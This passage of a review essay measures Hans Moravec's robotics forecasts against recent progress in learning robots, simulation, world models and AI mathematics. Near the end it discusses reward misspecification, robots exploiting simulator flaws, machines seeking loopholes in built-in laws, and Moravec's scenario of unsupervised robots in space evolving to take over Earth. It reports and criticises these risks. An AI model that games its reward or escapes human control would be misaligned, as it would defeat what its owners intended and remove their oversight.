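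Legged robots can nonetheless handle many stairs. Boston Dynamics began selling its four-legged Spot, which climbs stairs and crosses rubble, in 2020. Engineers thus met Moravec's requirement that robots cross difficult ground by using the legs he had rejected. His objection about power has held up better, since Brooks says that humanoids run for minutes rather than hours on a charge. Legs also create a safety problem. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on somebody. Makers can reduce the danger by building lighter robots, but those carry less.

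Wheels are therefore coming back. Galbot, another Chinese company, launched a two-armed robot on wheels for heavy factory loads in January 2026, and Brooks expects many future "humanoids" to have wheels instead of feet. A robot with a wheeled base, two arms and simple grippers would look much like the machine in Moravec's essay.

The simple robot that Moravec predicted by 2010 was not available by then and still isn't fully available. Customers can buy its body in quantity for the price of a car, but no robot on sale can yet do most of the jobs on Moravec's list without help.

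### How a robot learns from a banged elbow

The learning robot was due by 2020. Instead of "do A, then B", its programs would offer alternatives at every step: A1 or A2 or A3, then B1 or B2 or B3. In the Stroganoff example, A1 is chopping with the right hand and A2 with the left. Each alternative would have a weight, a number for how desirable it is. A "pain" program would detect trouble such as collisions and lower the weights of the alternatives the robot had just used. A "pleasure" program would raise them after a good result, such as a job finished efficiently. Moravec called this conditioned learning.

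Moravec gave no numbers, but suppose, as an example, that the right hand starts with a weight of 60 and the left with 40, and the robot picks each hand in proportion to its weight. Suppose also that the right elbow always hits the cabinet, and that each collision lowers the right hand's weight by 10.

| Collisions so far | Right-hand weight | Left-hand weight | Chance of using the right hand |
|---|---|---|---|
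| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 56% |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| 5 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 6 | 0 | 40 | 0% |

The robot stops using its right hand after six collisions, which would take about 16 dinners on average. The later collisions are further apart because the robot uses that hand less and less. Rewarding the left hand for each job it does without a collision would speed up the switch.

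Jobs with more steps create two difficulties. First, the pain program lowers the weights of all the recent choices, so a good way of gripping the knife is also penalized for a problem with the elbow. Repetition can correct this if the same grip is also used in successful jobs. Second, choices depend on one another. With three alternatives at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 ways to do the job but only 30 weights. If the left hand works well only when the chopping board is on the left, a single weight for the left hand cannot represent that.

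Moravec wrote that teaching such robots new tasks would be "very tedious", so he gave the next generation a simulator. In 2003 he kept the scheme almost unchanged, with "conditioning modules" that reward a robot for working fast and keeping its batteries charged, and penalise it for breaking or hitting things.

### Learning on real robots

The general method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and shifts toward actions that lead to more reward. By 2020, when Moravec's learning robot was due, the method worked on physical robots in laboratories. In *QT-Opt* (2018), Dmitry Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google trained robot arms to pick objects out of a bin. The program received a reward when the gripper had lifted something and a small penalty for each step it took. After 580,000 attempts across several robots, it succeeded in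 96% of its grasps on new objects, compared with 78% for an earlier Google system.

This is much like the pleasure and pain Moravec described, and it arrived on schedule. But it took far more practice than one household could provide. A single robot making one attempt a minute, day and night, would need more than a year to make 580,000 attempts, and it would learn only how to pick things up.

Recent systems need less practice, mainly because they begin with human demonstrations and accept corrections. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Jianlan Luo and colleagues (2025) taught robot arms tasks such as fitting parts to a computer motherboard, with a person taking over briefly when the robot was going wrong. Within one to two and a half hours of practice, the robots succeeded nearly every time, about twice as often as robots that only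 imitated people.

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, applied the idea to longer household and factory jobs in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). Its robots practised making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, learning from their own attempts and from human corrections. On the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made coffee for 13 hours. The robots did get better at their jobs by doing them, but these results don't show how often somebody would have to step in over a month of work in a café.

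Moravec imagined each learning robot adapting to its owner's kitchen and acquiring "a distinct character" from its surroundings. Companies now mostly gather experience from many robots, train one program on large computers and copy it to all of them. In Counterpoint's figures, producing training data is among the main uses of humanoids. Central training lets every robot benefit from one robot's mistake, but it helps less with a problem specific to one home, such as an awkward cabinet, and the owner may again have to wait for the manufacturer to fix it.

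The learning method worked in the laboratory by 2020, but the learning robot was not yet a product. It could hardly have been one, because it was supposed to be an improved version of the universal robot, which nobody was selling.

### Neural networks

Both Google's bin-picking arms and the robots at Physical Intelligence learn with neural networks, which Moravec had listed among the fads of the 1980s. He had some reason to be suspicious, because he had watched one group after another arrive from other parts of computer science with a favourite method to apply to robots. But by 1989 Dean Pomerleau, at Moravec's own university, Carnegie Mellon, had trained a small neural network to steer a van along a road from camera images.

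In 2003 Moravec was a little more favourable to neural networks, calling them "useful in certain limited areas", such as spotting credit card fraud, where the clues are hard to write down and banks have billions of transactions to learn from. In other areas, he wrote, they needed huge numbers of examples to learn simple relationships and forgot old lessons when they learned new ones, and more specialised learning programs usually did better.

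Those criticisms were fair at the time, and networks still need huge numbers of examples, but researchers have since acquired the examples and the computers to use them. According to Brooks, the basic parts of today's networks date from between the 1940s and the early 1980s. Progress was slow for another thirty years. Then, around 2012, networks with about twelve layers, instead of the earlier two or three, unexpectedly beat most other approaches to computer vision. Moravec had treated fraud detection as a special case because it came with so much data, but it turned out to be an early example of what networks could generally do with enough data.

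Neural networks also overcame the weakness in Moravec's weights. A network calculates the next movement from camera images instead of storing one number for "use the left hand", so it can prefer the left hand when the board is on the left and the right hand otherwise. Many current humanoids use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Galbot, for instance, has developed its own for factory work.

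Moravec was closer to the truth about how robots would do arithmetic than about how they would be programmed. He thought array processors could speed up heavy numerical work by performing the same operation on long streams of numbers. Graphics chips do this, and they run the neural networks in today's robots. But he expected engineers to write the programs and work out the geometry themselves. He also listed "massive parallelism" as a fad, but a modern robot's computer does thousands of calculations at once.

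Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are training robot hands largely on video of people at work, which doesn't record touch or force. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands beyond 2036. The motherboard experiments suggest that robots can learn quite delicate work when they practise with real parts, but each of those robots learned a particular task with a person standing by. A robot that cooks a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen has to do hundreds of such tasks, many for the first time.

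## Rehearsal, reasoning and the replacement of human work

### Practice in simulation

The learning robot had to make its mistakes in a real kitchen. Its successor, due between 2020 and 2030, would make them in a world model, software that predicts what will happen around the robot, including the effects of its own actions. The robot would cook the Stroganoff many times in simulation before cooking it for real. Whenever the simulated elbow hit the simulated cabinet, the program would change the weights as if the collision had really happened. If the robot needed 16 dinners to learn to stop using its right hand, it could simulate all 16 and use its left hand for the first real one.

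Moravec saw other uses for the simulator. After a job, the robot could replay what it had done and try variations. It could also work out new programs for itself. A simple judging program would measure how close each simulated attempt came to completing the task and supply the "good" and "bad" signals for learning.

Rehearsal is only as useful as the simulation is accurate. If the world model puts a kitchen cabinet ten centimetres too far away, the simulated elbow never hits it, and the robot learns a movement that will bang its elbow on the real cabinet.

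Roboticists now often train robots in simulation, though usually in the laboratory rather than in the customer's home. The method worked before the period Moravec had forecast for it. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) count among the method's successes a robot hand that OpenAI taught to solve a Rubik's cube in 2019.

Robots trained in simulation lose some of their skill in the real world. To reduce this loss, researchers often vary the simulation at random so that the program doesn't depend on details that real rooms lack. In *DexSim2Real* (2026), a robot trained with plain random variation stacked objects successfully 88.5% of the time in simulation but only 58.3% in reality. When the researchers used a large AI model to choose more realistic variations, the rate fell only from 93.1% to 85.7%. Over six real tasks, their method succeeded 78.2% of the time.

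Humanoids can learn this way too. *FetchMan* (2026) trained Unitree's G1 entirely in simulation to walk to an object and pick it up. The real robot succeeded 73.3% of the time in scenes it had not seen before. But this result depended heavily on the program that processed the camera images. With a different program, the robot still had some success in simulation but never completed the full task in reality.

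Other results are much worse. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best of five robot programs trained only on simulated data succeeded in 25% of its attempts at four real tasks. That program put a banana on a plate four times out of ten and hung a mug on a rack once.

Simulation is useful mainly because it can produce varied demonstrations with little effort. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), 100 simulated demonstrations taught a humanoid about as well as 100 real ones. The researchers then made 800 simulated demonstrations covering more situations. When they moved the robot, the table or the objects, the robot trained on these succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the one trained on 100 real demonstrations. The simulated set was eight times as large, but a simulator can produce the extra 700 demonstrations without anyone rearranging a real scene.

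### Simulators learned from video

Moravec thought building good simulators would take "a large community of patient researchers". A robot entering a new kitchen would need to know what counters look like, what is probably on them and how hard to turn a tap. In 1999 he estimated that the job would take thousands of programmers, along with robots that gathered experience.

That was a fair description of hand-built simulators, in which someone has to model each object and arrange each scene. A newer kind of simulator is a network that learns from recordings of robots at work. Given a camera image and a proposed movement, it generates video of the predicted result.

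Sharma and colleagues compared the two kinds of simulator using copies of a robot arm program that had learned by imitating human demonstrations. They trained one copy further in a hand-built simulator and another in a learned world model, where OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each attempt as a success or a failure from the generated video. GPT-4o's role closely resembles that of the judging program in Moravec's essay. The researchers then tested the programs on real robots.

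| Real-robot success rate | Imitation only | After practice in the hand-built simulator | After practice in the learned world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put a toy eggplant in a sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put a toy eggplant in a basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The learned model did better than the hand-built simulator on three of the four tasks, even though the simulator included copies of the exact test set-ups. In another experiment, the program rehearsed from a single starting image of each test scene, much as Moravec's robot would look round a kitchen and practise before starting. Its success rate at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but it generally got worse at the other tasks. The main training run had also needed four data-centre graphics chips for one to two days, a long delay if a robot had to practise this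 way before cooking a meal.

Learned world models can wrongly predict the results of a robot's mistakes, which is a serious weakness for rehearsal. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, tested six of them on 1,750 sequences of movements and compared the generated video with what happened in a hand-built simulator. All six made larger errors when the movements differed from those in expert demonstrations. Sometimes the picture broke down, and sometimes it looked convincing but showed the arm doing something other than what the program had commanded. Expert demonstrations seldom include mistakes such as banging an elbow, so a model trained only on them is a poor guide to what happens when a robot makes one.

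The errors shrank when Chen and colleagues added clumsy and random movements, mostly from the hand-built simulator, to the training data. Video has therefore replaced much of the manual description of kitchens, such as what a counter looks like, but programmers still build simulators to train and check the learned models. Brooks's objection that video leaves out force also applies to Moravec's example of turning a tap.

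Developers also use learned models to estimate how often a robot program will succeed before they try it on a real machine, according to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026). This is rehearsal by the people who make robots, whereas Moravec forecast that by 2030 a robot would rehearse its own jobs in its owner's kitchen.

### Superhuman reasoning

Moravec wrote that in forty years, around 2031, the AI industry's reasoning programs "should be quite superhuman". Mathematics is a good test of this prediction because other people or programs can check the answers. It is also a lenient test, because mathematical problems provide the small amounts of clear and correct information that Moravec observed reasoning programs needed.

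In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a rescaled grid gives slightly more than any fixed multiple of *n* when *n* is large. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the number of pairs would be at most *n* raised to a power that approaches 1 as *n* grows.

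The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, in which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that the amount can be 0.014, which means that every millionfold increase in the number of points raises the guaranteed number of pairs per point by about 21%.

OpenAI (2026) explains that Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model produced its arrangements by replacing these with more complicated number systems, whose extra symmetries create more pairs of points at the right distance. Number theorists knew these tools well but were surprised that they applied to points on a plane. The model was general-purpose and had no special training for mathematics.

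Outside mathematicians checked and explained the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). They found the original completely valid, though people then improved it considerably. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, one of these mathematicians, spent the evening after hearing the news adjusting his view of the world. He asks whether anyone can still name a mathematical ability that people have and AI lacks.

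Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, was more restrained, telling Scientific American in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Several experts added that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been richer than a counterexample, because it would probably have needed new ideas that mathematicians could use elsewhere. These are reasonable limits on what this one result shows, but people also solve many hard problems by combining known tools in an unexpected place.

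In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), researchers gave the same problem to a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it had arrived at the same central approach, so the earlier success was not a fluke of one company's model.

By October, OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). By OpenAI's count, the model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. A proof-checking program had accepted complete proofs for 42%, though nobody had yet confirmed that the problems as stated to the program matched the originals. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, so the model was also proving general statements. OpenAI later withdrew three of the proofs. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that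 each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The four-dimensional sphere is the surface of a ball in five-dimensional space. Mathematicians already knew, from work by Michael Freedman in 1982, when a space can be matched to this sphere continuously, with no tearing. They did not know whether such a match could always be smooth as well. (Matching each number *x* with *x*³ shows the difference. The match is continuous in both directions, but the return trip has an infinitely steep slope at zero.)

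A single "exotic" sphere, which can be matched to the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly, is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, accepted the proof that one exists. The model's six papers also include an argument that there are infinitely many. The Lean proof does not cover that claim, and specialists have only begun to examine it.

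In mathematics, Moravec's superhuman reasoner has arrived about five years earlier than he predicted. No human mathematician has solved so many open problems across most of the subject, and people had worked on the Erdős problem for 80 years. The model failed on more than nine-tenths of the problems it received, but the problems were chosen because people had failed to solve them too.

Moravec was wrong about the kind of program that would learn to reason. In 1999 he expected a sophisticated descendant of theorem provers and expert systems, which follow rules that people write. The successful programs are neural networks trained on enormous quantities of text. Lean is closer to what he had in mind, but here it only checked the proof.

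### Giving the reasoner a body

The essay's forecast for 2030–2040 depends on joining a good reasoning program to the robot's simulator. Moravec thought the combination would give a machine "most of the abilities of a human being". Camera data was too bulky and unreliable for the reasoning programs of 1991, but the simulator would hold the same information in a tidy form, for example as the fact that a knife is on the countertop.

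In the Britannica entry, Moravec added that the symbols in a reasoning program mean nothing until a person interprets them. A medical program needs people to type in the symptoms and carry out the treatment. The simulator would do both jobs for a robot, turning camera images into symbols and the reasoning program's decisions into movements.

*Skill2Real* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system. One part learns short skills by practising in simulation. The other, a general reasoning model, plans how to sequence those skills and what to do when a step fails. Across four tasks on a real robot arm, the skills raised the average share of a task that the system completed from 27.5% to 78.75%.

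In their simulated tests, reasoning alone achieved little. On long tasks that were new to the system, OpenAI's Astra succeeded 2% of the time without the learned skills and 56.3% with them, while Anthropic's Opus 5 went from 0.5% to 49%. In this system, practice in simulation supplied the skills the reasoning models lacked, which fits Moravec's view that perception and movement are the harder part of the problem.

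Most robot models now in use reverse Moravec's bottom-up route, which left reasoning until last. OpenVLA, which Sharma and colleagues trained, is built on Llama 2, a language model that Meta had trained on text. OpenVLA's developers added vision and then trained the combined model on recordings of robots, so that the part of the network that had output words would output movements instead.

This order suits the available data, because the internet holds vast amounts of text and pictures, while recordings of robots are scarce and expensive. The order also lets the network use camera images directly, so a robot can follow a spoken request without a simulator to translate.

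But starting with language has not made the physical part easy. OpenVLA began with knowledge of words and pictures, yet after learning from human demonstrations it still put the eggplant in the sink only 4% of the time. Practice in a world model raised that to 72%. A model can evidently learn about the world from text before it learns to move, which the bottom-up route did not allow for, but movement can still be harder to learn. Moravec's timetable puts a robot with most human abilities at 2040, and handling mugs and drawers is now a bigger obstacle to it than mathematics.

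### Replacing people at work

Moravec predicted that from 2050 onward, the reasoning robots and their successors "could replace human beings in every essential task". Machines would run the companies and do the research as well as the manual work. Production would move into space, where machines can work well and resources are more plentiful, and the Earth would become a kind of nature reserve for people, supported by the industry in space.

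Progress on the non-physical part of this forecast has been very fast. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

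The best agent still fails at three-fifths of the projects. The index also covers only work that a freelancer can deliver as computer files, so it leaves out nursing, plumbing, cooking and all other physical work. It leaves out much office work too, such as managing a team or teaching a pupil. Moravec's forecast covers all of these, so even a score of 100% would leave the half of it about robots untested.

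The essay gives two accounts of what robots would want. Near the beginning, Moravec writes that they will make more and more decisions for themselves and slowly develop "purposes of their own". Near the end, he describes them as sharing our goals and being shaped by our values. These accounts are compatible if robots are like children, who grow up with their parents' values and then make their own plans, and Moravec clearly thought of them this way. But children sometimes reject their parents' values, and the essay does not explain why robots would not.

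Moravec's own learning scheme gives some reason for concern, because a conditioned robot comes to prefer whatever its pleasure program rewards, which may differ from what its owner intended. Sharma and colleagues see a version of this risk in their much simpler system, where a robot program could learn to exploit mistakes in the simulated physics instead of learning the task.

When Platt pressed him on this in 1995, Moravec was less reassuring than he had been in the essay. He proposed taxing the automated companies, giving everybody a pension from birth, and building laws into the companies' programs to keep them obedient. Platt asked whether the machines would look for loopholes, as companies do now. Moravec agreed the system was unstable and said everything would depend on how people designed it.

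He also described how it could fail. If a company went bankrupt and left its research robots unsupervised in space, they would compete and evolve until they wanted the Earth for themselves. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless" but did not think humanity would last long after it, which made the nature reserve he had described in 1991 temporary.

Some of Moravec's readers were appalled. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, said *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" about Moravec's ideas in an essay for *The New York Review of Books*. Platt, who reports both remarks, says other critics complained that the vision had no place for art or culture and that mass unemployment would leave people without a purpose.

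Moravec replied that robots would no more mean our extinction than children mean the extinction of their parents. He said nobody would force the machines on anyone, because people would choose to buy a cleaning robot, then one that learns, and then one that seems to care about them. This answer is weak because someone who declines to buy a robot still has to live in an economy where everyone else has bought one, and no customer chooses the bankrupt company's machines in space. The comparison with children also assumes that the robots will keep our values, which is the point in dispute.

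Penrose disagreed with Moravec on a more basic point. In his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*, he argued that human understanding, including mathematical insight, cannot be the product of computation alone. Moravec replied in 1999 that he saw no good evidence that the brain does anything a computer could not simulate, though he allowed that brilliant people could disagree. Computers now do original mathematical research of a kind that seemed to require insight, so the proofs of 2026 favour Moravec on mathematics, but they do not settle whether a computer can be conscious.

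That question matters most for the thought experiment at the end of the essay's section on 2050 and after. A robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain, writes a program that does the same work and, once the patient is satisfied with the match, removes the tissue. It repeats this with each layer until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer, which the surgeon connects to a new body. The patient can then think 10,000 times faster and finds old friends tediously slow. Platt traces the idea to Moravec's schooldays, when Moravec asked a fellow student at what point a person would stop being human if someone replaced their neurons one at a time. The patient survives the operation if Moravec is right about computation but dies if Penrose is right, even though the resulting machine would say the patient had survived.
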